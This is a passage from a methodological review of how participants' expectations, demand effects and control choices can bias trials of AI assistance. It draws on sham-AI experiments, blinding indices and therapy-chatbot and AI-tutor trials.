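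It is hard to change how an AI is described without changing anything else. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), researchers added a bot to group discussions under the name "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)". Messages from the two moderator versions also appeared in orange, so comparing "Alex" with "Alex (Moderator)" cannot separate the effect of the title from that of the colour. The two moderator versions differ only in the word "AI".

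Descriptions can also fail to change what people believe, as the negative description did in the letter experiment in *AI enhances our performance* (2023). With a chat assistant, a description can only make people think better or worse of it. Researchers can find out how much these opinions affect their result, but not what would happen if people didn't know an AI was helping.

### A control that raises equal expectations

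Researchers can give the control group a different kind of help that seems just as promising. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* compared a coaching app with a placebo app that offered questionnaires and exercises in attention and memory. The researchers designed the placebo so that both groups would have similar hopes of improvement, motivation to feel better and desire to please the experimenters.

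For a trial of AI assistance, the equivalent might be a well-organised expert guide with a good search tool, which the researchers introduce as enthusiastically as they do the AI. Control participants would then have less reason to feel left out. But the guide is expensive to produce, and the trial would measure how much better the AI is than the guide.

The control can also be too helpful or too disappointing. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn that a dull control inflates a chatbot's apparent benefit, while a control with active elements can hide a real benefit. They say that trials often compare a highly engaging chatbot with something minimal, such as basic educational material, and they are planning a review of how common this is. Overselling a control may also backfire. Kosch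 and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had read good reviews of an unenjoyable game rated it especially harshly.

Sometimes the best control is the same AI used for something else. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* discusses a trial by MIT and OpenAI of how talking to a chatbot affects people's wellbeing. It argues that a waiting list would be a poor control because it couldn't separate the effect of personal conversations from the effect of using a chatbot at all. People who talk to the same chatbot about impersonal subjects are a better comparison, because they use the same technology and probably have similar beliefs about it.

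### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, several of which deal with control conditions. It recommends that researchers:

- state and justify their choice of control, which may be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice;
- give the control group a placeholder interface, and test both interfaces in a pilot;
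- match the two conditions for mental effort, access to information and complexity, and avoid giving the AI group extra training or a better interface;
- report separately whether participants, staff, assessors and analysts knew who had the AI, and say so plainly if blinding was impossible.

A placeholder interface with a greyed-out chat window may remind participants that they are missing the AI's help. Giving all groups access to the same information could also remove a real benefit of the AI, if it helps mainly by finding things that people would not have found themselves.

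The guidelines list possible controls but don't specify which one suits which question. An alternative tool is better than a placeholder if the main worry is discouragement, while a placeholder is better if the AI comes in an unusually good interface. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

### Deception and consent

Most designs that change belief involve some deception, though the degree varies. In an ordinary blind trial, people know they may get a placebo, and researchers withhold only which treatment each person has. In a balanced placebo design, researchers lie to two of the four groups. Miller and colleagues therefore reject the common defence that the design is no more deceptive than any other placebo study. Researchers also lie when they tell participants that a sham AI works.

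The American Psychological Association permits deception only if the study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method would work. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible and let people withdraw their data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), for example, the online participants read a full explanation before receiving their completion code, and they could withdraw their data.

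Miller and colleagues think these conditions are not enough, because people who learn of a deception afterwards never had the chance to refuse it. They recommend *authorised deception*, in which researchers disclose in the consent form that they have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study. The researchers also state in the form that an ethics committee has checked the description of the main risks, and that they will explain everything at the end.

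Such a warning could make people suspicious, though the limited evidence is reassuring. Holmes and Bennett told students to expect painful electric shocks that never came. Students who had read that psychologists occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the others. This was a weak test because the warning did not concern their particular experiment. Enck and colleagues cite a trial of placebo pain relief in which authorised deception did not distort the results. A warning might do more damage in a study of AI, because participants who know something is false may immediately suspect the AI.

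Deception can also harm later studies. Miller and colleagues warn that patients who discover it may be less willing to volunteer again. Psychology students often already know that experimenters sometimes lie, and people who regularly take part in online studies may learn this too. Someone who has just found out that one AI was a sham has good reason to doubt the next description of an AI, even if it is true. If enough participants become this doubtful, experiments that rely on such descriptions will become less informative.

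Telling people that they "may or may not have an AI" avoids lying to them, but it changes what the study measures. If people then half-believe that an AI is helping, and half-belief has half the effect of full belief, the sham group in the invented example would average 51.5 and the AI group 64. The difference would be 12.5 points instead of the 15 found among people who are sure they have an AI, as real users usually are. Partial disclosure also can't hide from people whether they have a chat assistant.

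### An uplift trial

For an uplift trial, the best design usually has three groups: one with no AI, one with an older model and one with the new model. Both models should have the same neutral name and interface. Researchers should tell participants from the start that they may get either model or none, so the trial doesn't require deception.

The difference between the two models measures what the new one adds when people start with the same beliefs, so it is the figure to use when deciding whether to release the new model. The difference between the new model and no AI is better for forecasts, but it also includes the effect of any discouragement in the group without AI. Researchers could reduce that discouragement by offering the group access to the AI after the study, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends.

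The researchers should also randomly split the new-model group in half and give each half a different but accurate description of the model, one stressing its strengths and the other its mistakes. If the two halves expect different things but perform equally well, opinions of the model probably don't explain much of the result. This check doesn't require recruiting a separate group, but the trial has to be large enough to detect a difference between the halves.

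Researchers can stay blind even when participants can't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the researchers who collected the data had no access to the answers, except those to two public tests, and saw no results until they had finished.

### A persuasion evaluation

Here, all participants can talk to an AI and know that they are doing so. One group, the control, should discuss an unrelated subject. A second should talk to an AI that argues without evidence, which acts as a partial sham, as it did in the *Just the Facts* experiment. A third should talk to the AI with its full capabilities.

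Researchers can measure the effect of belief by varying how much they truthfully disclose. They could tell half of each group only that the partner is an AI, and tell the other half who gave it instructions and why as well. For people in the unrelated conversation, the fuller disclosure should state that conversation's actual purpose.

When comparing an AI with human persuaders, researchers should tell participants that their partner may be a person or an AI. They should test the AI at its natural speed and length, test it again at a human pace, and report both results. Telling participants that an AI is human is justified only when the study is about impersonation, since no honest label can reproduce that situation.

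### An oversight experiment

Researchers can change how many errors overseers expect without deceiving them. Suppose each overseer checks 200 answers, and 20 of these, 10 faulty and 10 sound, are the same for everyone. For one group, the other 180 answers are all sound, so 5 percent of the full set is faulty. For the other group, 90 of the 180 are faulty, so 50 percent of the full set is faulty. The researchers tell each group its true error rate and compare how the groups judge the 20 shared answers.

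Within each group, some overseers should work alone, some should get the help under test, such as a critique, and some should get a sham critique of the same length that points to random passages. The sham shows how much of the benefit comes from being prompted to look again. It requires authorised deception, or at least a warning that some critiques may be useless.

If a real critique improves discrimination (d′) as much when 5 percent of answers contain errors as when 50 percent do, the result probably applies to less suspicious overseers too. If it works at only one error rate, researchers should report that rate with the result. The main drawback is time, because overseers must check many sound answers for errors to be rare. The shared answers should come late in the set, after people have had time to become trusting or suspicious. Their expectations will then reflect both what they were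 told and what they have seen, as they would in a real job.

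## What can be measured when participants cannot be blinded?

Even when participants know whether they have an AI, researchers can measure what participants expect from it, whether they believe what they have read about it, and how much they try to please the researchers. These measurements can make belief a more or less plausible explanation for a result, but they can't be used to determine how much of the result belief caused. Most trials of AI assistance are also too small to detect a belief effect of a realistic size.

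### Asking people what they expect

Psychologists who study brain training faced this problem before AI researchers did. Nobody can spend ten hours on a training program without knowing what kind it is. Many of these psychologists used an active control, a group that spends the same time on some other activity. Boot, Simons and colleagues argued in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that an active control controls for placebo effects only if its members expect the same improvement as the people who get the treatment.

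Studies had found that action video games improved attention and perception more than games like Tetris did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies* describes two surveys, of 200 people each, that measured what people expected from such games. Respondents watched a clip of an action game or a control game, saw how the attention and perception tests worked, and said whether playing the game would improve their scores. They expected more improvement from the action game on exactly the tests where the earlier studies had found larger gains.

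That match makes expectation a possible explanation for the gains, but people may just have guessed correctly what each game trains. Studies of AI have the same problem. Novices are right to expect a chatbot to help with biology questions, so their scores would match their expectations even if the expectations had no effect. A mismatch is more informative. The programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time but took longer with it, so their expectations can't have produced the result in any simple way.

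Researchers should ask participants what they expect for each outcome separately. Someone with only a search engine may expect to find facts as well as someone with an AI, but to write a worse report. In their letter experiment, Kloft and colleagues asked participants to rate a statement that they would do better with the AI, move a slider between "slower" and "faster", and predict how many of 200 letters they would get right with and without the AI. After the task, participants answered the same questions in the past tense. The predictions are the most useful, because researchers can compare them directly with scores. The rating is the weakest, because its wording mentions only the possibility that the AI helps.

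In a trial where people write reports with either an AI or a search engine, suitable questions would be:

- How many reports do you expect to finish today?
- How many factual errors do you expect an expert to find in each one?
- Would an AI make your reports better, worse or no different?
- At the end: how many errors do you think the expert will find, and what do you think the researchers hoped to show?

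Both groups should answer the first three questions before they learn their assignment and again just afterwards. The earlier answers show what people believed when they arrived, and the change in their answers shows how pleased or disappointed they were with their group. The eight-week laboratory trial included neither measure.

Asking participants what they expect can also create the expectation. People who are asked about errors learn that errors matter, and people who have predicted a high score may work harder to reach it. Waltrip (2020), in *Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement*, hid one question about the effectiveness of brain training among four irrelevant ones. Boot and colleagues recommend asking a separate sample of people who never do the task. This can't influence the trial, but it doesn't measure what the trial's own participants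 expect. Researchers can also ask a random half of the participants beforehand and the rest only afterwards. If the two halves perform alike, asking beforehand probably had little effect.

### Expectations that begin with the advertisement

People may form expectations before they arrive. In *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*, Jarrett (2016) describes an experiment in which Foroughi and colleagues recruited 50 people with two flyers. One advertised brain training and said it could improve thinking, while the other just asked for participants. Everyone took intelligence tests, did one hour of a memory exercise and took more tests the next day. Only the people who had answered the brain training flyer improved on the tests, although both groups did equally well on the exercise. An hour is too short for the training to have had a real effect.

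The experiment doesn't show that the suggestive flyer alone raised the scores, because people chose which flyer to answer. Those who answered the suggestive one also believed more strongly that intelligence can change. They may have already held that belief and tried harder on the second set of tests because of it.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2021) reports that an earlier study with the same recruitment method and sample size, but with groups matched on their beliefs about intelligence, found no improvement in either group. In the paper's own experiment, all 50 participants had answered a suggestive poster. Half believed that intelligence can grow and half that it is fixed, and the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts. But with 25 people in each group, an experiment can reliably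 detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Waltrip used two similar flyers and found unexpected differences in performance between the people they attracted, but these participants had again selected themselves into the groups.

A flyer that promises a chance to test a powerful new AI will probably attract enthusiasts, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion of AI. A trial should therefore use one neutral advertisement for all its groups and publish the wording.

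*Expectation effects in working memory training* (Parong, Seitz and colleagues, 2022) avoided self-selection by assigning expectations at random. About 125 participants did several sessions of either memory training or a trivia game. In each group, the researchers led some people to expect improvement and others to expect decline, through what they told them and experiences designed to support it. Afterwards, people led to expect improvement rated the effectiveness of cognitive training at 5.24 out of 7, while those led to expect decline rated it at 4.07, which is neutral rather than pessimistic.

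The positive group did better on a set of ten cognitive tests (one-sided p = 0.044), though the usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. The size of the effect did not clearly depend on which training people had done, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers told participants the truth. This is the most relevant evidence, though weak, that expectations can affect performance over a study lasting several sessions.

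### Why measured expectations can't be subtracted

Most trials measure expectations without randomising them, which can make the results of a mediation analysis badly wrong. This analysis adds the measured expectations to the statistical model and treats any fall in the AI's estimated effect as the part that expectation caused.

Suppose people with an AI score 10 points higher than people without one, and their expectations are 2 points higher on a seven-point scale. Suppose also that within each group, each extra point of expectation is associated with 3 extra points of score. A model that adjusts for expectation will attribute 2 × 3 = 6 points of the gain to expectation and the other 4 to the AI. But if expectation is associated with score only because skilled people know they are skilled, expectation caused none of the gain and the AI caused all 10 points.

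The model can also miss a real effect of expectation. If the least skilled people expect the most from AI, their low scores may cancel out the benefit of high expectations. Adding skill to the model helps only if the researchers measured it well, and they would need to do the same for motivation, experience with AI and anything else that affects both expectation and performance.

If participants report their expectations after the task, their answers partly reflect how well it went. A single question is also a noisy measure, and the noise usually leads researchers to underestimate the role of expectation. Parong and colleagues add that people may not be able to report the expectations that matter, since placebos have relieved pain in people who said they expected no relief.

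Randomising the description of the AI gives a better estimate of how much expectations affect scores. Suppose a favourable description raises expectations by 1 point and scores by half a point. Then a 2-point gap in expectations between the AI group and the control group would account for about 1 point of the 10-point difference in their scores. This calculation assumes that the description affects scores only by changing expectations, which would be false if it also taught people how to use the AI. It also assumes that expectations affect scores as much for people without an AI as for people with one.

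### Checking what people believe

Trials with blinding often ask people to guess which group they are in. Bang's blinding index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare with two alternatives, summarises the guesses in one group:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all respondents, including those who answered "don't know"

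It is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone is wrong. Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding, but that cut-off is only a rule of thumb.

One of Muñoz Laguna and colleagues' examples is a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial readings that either an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had made of heart scans. When the AI had made the reading, the cardiologists guessed the source correctly 557 times and incorrectly 427 times, and answered "don't know" 756 times. The index is (557 − 427) / 1,740 = 0.07, so they could hardly tell that these readings came from the AI.

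The index is much less useful for people using a chat assistant, since nearly all of them will know what they have and the result will be close to 1. It is more informative for people who mark those users' work, readers of text from an undisclosed source, or users who might have either of two models. In the debate experiment, about three quarters of GPT-4's opponents recognised it as an AI. If everyone made a guess, the index would be about 0.5 for GPT-4's opponents and about 0.04 for people who debated a human.

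Researchers need to look at every group before interpreting the index. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 people who got real acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 19 of the 21 who got a sham. The index was 1 in the first group and −0.81 in the second, both far from 0, even though the two groups had nearly the same beliefs. A study with a sham AI should aim for this pattern, because everyone in it needs to believe that the AI works.

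"Don't know" is also hard to interpret. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* points out that people who do have a suspicion may choose it to seem balanced. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) describes a heart trial in which 29 percent of patients answered "don't know" at one site and 72 percent at another. Petroff and colleagues attribute the gap to how staff and patients interacted. They suggest leaving the option out and using the difference between the groups in the share who guess "treatment" as the index. Leaving it out forces people with no idea to pick at random, and some may refuse to answer.

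They also recommend asking participants to guess their group soon after assignment. Later, people who have done well may conclude that they had the better treatment, so a correct guess could mean that the treatment works rather than that blinding failed. In a comparison of two AI models, researchers should ask after the first few replies and again at the end.

### Putting bounds on demand effects

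Researchers can estimate how much participants try to please them by telling some participants what result they expect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) uses a method in which researchers tell one group that they expect a result in one direction and tell another group the opposite, as the World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects* explains. If these messages are at least as strong as any hints participants pick up for themselves, behaviour without a demand effect should lie between that of the two groups.

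Applied to the invented trial described earlier, in which people with a known AI scored 68 and people without one scored 50, the method could give these results:

| | Told that researchers expect their group to do badly | Told that researchers expect their group to do well |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49 | 51 |
| AI | 67 | 69 |

The smallest effect consistent with these scores is 67 − 51 = 16 points, and the largest is 69 − 49 = 20, so demand could explain at most 2 points of the 18-point gap.

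In de Quidt and colleagues' seven experiments, about 19,000 people played 11 standard economic games, and the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is modest, but it isn't negligible if the effect under study is only 0.2. The *Online Appendix* reports much stronger responses from participants who made the same decision with and without a message. When the message encouraged generosity in a game about sharing money, they gave 0.51 standard deviations more. Of 266 people, 180 moved in the requested direction and only seven moved the other way. Seeing both versions probably made the request easier to notice.

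Survey experiments have shown less sensitivity to demand. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants and found little sign that people adjusted their answers to suit a hypothesis. Even offering participants money to give the answers the researchers expected did not consistently change their responses in that direction.

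These results may be less reassuring than they look. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Sood's objection that the null result may reflect how little attention online participants pay. Someone who skims the instructions can't act on a hint in them. A volunteer who spends eight weeks in a laboratory, or a programmer who talks regularly with the research team, has far more opportunity to learn what the researchers want. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand.

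In a study of AI, the messages could also change what participants expect of the AI. People who hear that the researchers expect the AI group to do well may infer that the AI is good. The bounds would then include some of the belief effect as well as the demand effect. Researchers can reduce this overlap by presenting the message as a hope rather than a forecast, and check for it by asking participants afterwards how much they expected the AI to help.

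### Objective outcomes, effort and blind assessors

An objective outcome, such as the number of working programs or correct diagnoses, doesn't depend on participants' ratings of their own performance, which may be too generous. In the sham experiments, belief changed these self-ratings more readily than scores. But someone who works harder because they have an AI will produce more working programs, so an objective outcome doesn't remove the effects of effort, discouragement or carelessness.

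Researchers can detect some of those effects by logging effort. They can record time on each task, the number of attempts, how often participants check their sources and when they give up. They can also ask, as Waltrip did, "How much effort did you use during the last task?", with answers from 1 to 10. They need to collect the same data from both groups.

Logs are hard to interpret as measures of effort. A person with an AI may type less because the AI is typing, and may stop early because the work is finished. The clearest evidence comes from behavior before the AI could have helped, such as how long people spend reading the instructions or whether they attempt an optional task. Even if the AI group puts in more effort, that may be because the system's answers gave them something useful to work on. Adjusting the result for effort therefore fails for the same reason as adjusting it for expectation.

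Using assessors who don't know the assignments prevents that knowledge from biasing their ratings. SPIRIT's *Blinding (masking)*, from a set of guidelines for planning clinical trials, quotes a protocol for a study in which neither patients nor staff could be blinded. A trained assessor who didn't know the assignments judged recovery, and patients had firm instructions not to reveal theirs. An employee outside the research team entered the data in separate files so that the researchers could analyse it without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

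A trial of AI assistance can copy all of this. Someone outside the team should also remove traces of AI use, such as pasted prompts or a chatbot's standard headings, before assessors see the work. Polished prose may still reveal which work came from the AI group, so the assessors should guess the source of each piece and the researchers should report the blinding index. Blind marking does not affect how participants behave or who refuses to take part.

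### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. For a belief effect of 0.2, n is about 390. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5 percent for new causal claims, which replaces 1.96 with 2.81:

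| Difference (standard deviations) | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 666 |
| 0.13 (the average demand bound) | 929 | 1,575 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,662 |

A trial of the median size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, with 55 people per group, can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. If its researchers gave each half of the AI group a different description, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.76 or more between the halves. Finding no difference would tell them little, because even if the two full groups had identical averages, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from −0.37 to 0.37. Only three of the 16 studies that the interviewees discussed had more than 1,000 participants.

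An interaction is even harder to detect. Testing whether belief matters more when the AI is real requires four groups, and detecting an interaction of 0.2 requires about 785 people in each. The total, about 3,140, is four times the number needed to detect a difference of the same size between two groups.

Weak descriptions increase the number of participants a trial needs. If a description changes the beliefs of only half its readers, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 on average, and the trial needs four times as many participants. A short pilot that asks people what they believe after reading the description is therefore worthwhile.

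Researchers can also reduce the number of participants they need by testing people beforehand. If pre-test scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them removes about half of the variation, and 200 people per group are enough instead of 390. Having each person work under both conditions can reduce the number further, provided that what they learn in one condition doesn't carry over to the other. Few laboratories could run an eight-week trial with even 200 people per group, so it makes more sense to measure the belief effect on a short version of the task, with a large online sample, and treat the result as a rough guide to the effect in the longer trial.

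### What a paper should report

*Principles and Guidelines* distinguishes between disclosing what researchers did, sharing the materials and having someone independent verify them. For beliefs about AI, even full disclosure would be an improvement. A paper on an open-label trial should include:

- the exact wording of the advertisement, the consent form and every description of the AI, along with the model's name and version;
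- what each group expected on each outcome, when the researchers asked, and how many people refused or dropped out after learning their assignment;
- who knew the assignments, with the counts of right, wrong and "don't know" guesses for anyone who was supposed to be blind;
- effort and time on task for every group, and whether the recording was the same for all of them;
- what participants thought the researchers hoped to find, and any bounds on demand effects;
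- the smallest belief effect that the trial could reliably have detected, in the same units as the main result.

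## Which published results are most open to doubt?

Published results are most open to doubt when they rely on people's own reports of what an AI did for them, those people knew they had the AI, and the comparison group had nothing. User studies of new AI interfaces, trials of therapy chatbots against a waiting list, and surveys of time saved all have at least two of these weaknesses. Results based on tests are less open to doubt, even if participants knew which condition they were in.

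A reader can check a study by asking five questions:

- Did participants know whether they had the AI?
- Did they report the outcome themselves?
- What did the control group get, and what did its members expect from it?
- Who scored the outcome, and did the scorers know who had the AI?
- How large is the effect compared with the belief effects that other experiments have measured?

Whether belief could explain a result depends on the kind of outcome. In the sham-AI experiments, performance improved by at most about 0.12 standard deviations, while a chatbot's introduction changed trust ratings by about 0.8. Belief is therefore unlikely to explain an effect of 0.3 on a short test marked by a computer, but it could plausibly explain the same effect on a questionnaire.

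Bad answers to these questions show only that expectations could have biased a result. To show that expectations did bias it, researchers have to vary what participants expect, or match it across conditions, and find that the effect changes.

### New interfaces

In a typical user study, people try a new AI interface and an older one and then rate both. These ratings are open to doubt because people can usually tell which interface is new and they score the outcome themselves. Kosch and colleagues describe several experiments in which such ratings were misleading. People preferred a robot that researchers had described as having many features to one described as having few, although the interface was the same. Adding an animation to a system raised ratings of its performance even when the system performed no better, or worse. In a comparison of two touch devices, ratings of how attractive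 and pleasant the devices were depended largely on how new they seemed.

Few researchers use a sham to check for this. Kosch and colleagues searched a library of computing research and found 420 publications that mentioned placebos. They removed those that mentioned them only as a method in medicine or psychology, which left 27, and four of these used a placebo control. The paper is inconsistent about the other 23. In the text, 12 acknowledged placebo effects as a possible problem and 11 were placebo studies, but the table swaps these numbers. The table's references support the text's count of 12 for the first group but include only nine different placebo studies, so two of the 27 publications are missing from the table.

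Four out of 27 is also a poor estimate of how often user studies have a placebo control. All 27 publications mentioned placebos, and most user studies probably don't, so the true share is likely to be much lower. But the search would have missed any study that used a sham but called it something else.

Placebo controls have become more common in trials of health software. In *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms*, Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026) found 30 blinded trials that measured depression and compared a digital treatment with a sham version. Four fifths of them had appeared since 2021. Druart and colleagues planned a review of controls in chatbot trials, but had not begun screening studies when they published its protocol in March 2026.

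Designers of new interfaces can reasonably reply that a weak study design does not always bias the results. For example, putting an AI label on an ordinary mouse did not improve its questionnaire ratings. Good ratings for a new interface are therefore weak evidence that it is better, but they are not evidence of a placebo effect.

### Therapy chatbots and waiting lists

Trials of therapy chatbots have the same weaknesses, but their results matter more. The best-known one tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College based on cognitive behavioural therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the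 other 104 on a waiting list.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51 percent reduction in depression symptoms. This is a before-and-after change among people who had the chatbot, Therabot, so it includes any recovery that would have happened anyway. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores fell over eight weeks by 7.93 points with Therabot and by 4.22 points on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 27. People on the waiting list therefore improved more than half as much without the chatbot as others did with it.

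The difference between the groups is still substantial. After four weeks it was 3.5 points for depression, or about 0.58 standard deviations of the change in scores. The published effects were 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. But participants knew whether they had Therabot, and they rated their own symptoms. They had also volunteered for a trial of a chatbot, so those on the waiting list may have been disappointed.

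Being on a waiting list can make people feel worse. *A dialectical behavior therapy skills training smartphone app for recurrent binge eating* reports that the average number of binges among people on the waiting list rose from 14 to 18 in six weeks, and acknowledges that this may have inflated the app's apparent benefit. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved, although they might have improved more if they had not been waiting. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*, which describes a planned trial of two Norwegian apps, rejects a waiting list partly because of this risk and chooses a placebo app instead. It adds that an app can't run out of places, so participants would see no good reason for having to wait.

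Heinz and colleagues attribute Therabot's success to its basis in established therapies, its constant availability and its personalised conversation. They planned for both groups to have similar contact with the research team. People used Therabot for about six hours on average. Politeness would not easily explain that much use, but people who expect a chatbot to help may use it more, and the trial cannot separate the effect of expectation from that of the replies' quality. Heinz and colleagues say future studies should include an active control.

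### Giving the control group something too

When researchers later compared other therapy chatbots with active controls, the chatbots' advantage mostly disappeared. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. The two chatbots did about equally well on one depression scale, where ChatMind and ChatGPT beat no treatment by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations respectively. Neither clearly beat no treatment on a second depression scale or on measures of anxiety and wellbeing.

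This result casts doubt on the value of ChatMind's therapy design, but it doesn't establish that belief caused the improvement. ChatGPT can give real support, and the researchers had asked people to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot. The untreated group was also effectively a waiting list, because the only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind, which everyone received at the end. With 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between them.

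McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested an app made by Limbic, where several of them worked. For six weeks, 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression had access to either the app, which includes a chatbot, or a digital workbook that taught the same course. App users spent an average of 61 minutes on the material, and workbook users spent 16. Depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 and 3.13 points, respectively.

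Participants knew whether they had the app and reported their own symptoms, so enthusiasm for AI could easily have biased the results in the app's favour, yet the app showed no visible advantage. The researchers had predicted that the app would do better, so their own hopes probably didn't shape the result.

McFadyen and colleagues argue that both treatments worked because both groups improved by more than people on waiting lists typically do. This comparison is not very reassuring, because depression scores fell by 2.63 points in four weeks on the waiting list in the Therabot trial, though those people were probably more unwell at the start. McFadyen and colleagues also note that people who used either treatment more improved faster. The material may have helped them, or people who were hopeful or already recovering may have been more willing to use it.

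The null result does not refute the Therabot trial either. People used Therabot for about six times as long as the Limbic app, whose users got an hour of therapy over six weeks. That may be too little to show what a chatbot can do.

In a UK AI Security Institute trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults all talked to the same model, GPT-4o, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, wellbeing was no better in the advice group than in the control group. Right after the conversation, it had been slightly lower in the advice group, perhaps because those participants had just been thinking about a problem.

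In that trial, about 76 percent of the people who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the AI's advice, but so did almost 60 percent of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. The 16-point difference is better evidence of the personal advice's influence than the 76 percent.

### What the reviews of chatbot trials can rule out

Two reviews of mental health chatbots give no clear evidence that waiting lists greatly inflate results. If they did, trials that use them should report larger effects than trials with active controls. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, which reviewed 29 trials, found a benefit for depression of 0.49 standard deviations with passive controls, such as waiting lists, and 0.60 with active ones. For anxiety, the benefit was 0.28 with passive controls and 0.18 with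 active ones. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, which pooled 14 trials, found effects about 0.20 larger with passive controls, but chance could easily explain the difference.

These comparisons are the best defence of the waiting-list trials, but they are imprecise. Given the intervals in the larger review, passive controls could have inflated the benefit by up to about 0.2 standard deviations for depression and 0.3 for anxiety. The average benefit for anxiety was only 0.26, so inflation of that size could account for all of it. "Active" is also a loose category. In the smaller review it includes reading material and routine care, which may raise participants' hopes far less than a new chatbot does.

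Other reviews agree that chatbots reduce reported depression but disagree about anxiety. Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, estimate benefits of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety from 39 trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* estimates 0.40 for depression and 0.03 for anxiety. Pooling more trials makes an average more precise but does not remove a bias that most of the trials share.

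In Hosono and colleagues' sham trials, depression scores in the sham groups improved by 0.44 standard deviations, which is a rough guide to how much people improve without the active part of a treatment. This is a placebo response, which includes changes that would have happened anyway, rather than a placebo effect. People with higher initial scores improved more, as regression to the mean would predict. In eight of the 30 trials, only the staff were blind, so participants may have known that they had the control version. The figure is therefore useful for judging before-and-after improvements, such as Therabot's 51 percent, but not differences between groups.

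Kuta and colleagues' trial provides a better comparison for Therabot. In that trial, a general chatbot reduced depression by 0.44 standard deviations more than a waiting list did. If it had the same effect on Therabot's participants, belief and ordinary conversation together would account for about three quarters of Therabot's advantage. The two trials recruited very different people, so this is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how much of the 0.44 comes from belief and how much from helpful conversation. A trial comparing Therabot, a general chatbot presented as Therabot, and a waiting list would at least show what Therabot's design adds.

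Studies with no control group are weaker still. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that students' anxiety and wellbeing improved during group therapy combined with a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that the therapy sessions, extra attention or enthusiasm for a new tool could explain the improvements. Some students found the chatbot's replies repetitive by the end of the four weeks, so a longer study might have found less enthusiasm.

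### AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors usually measure learning with a test rather than relying on students' opinions of how much they learned, but excitement about a tutor may still raise scores by making students study harder. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard study one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group activities. Half had the tutor first and half the class. The students learned more with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated.

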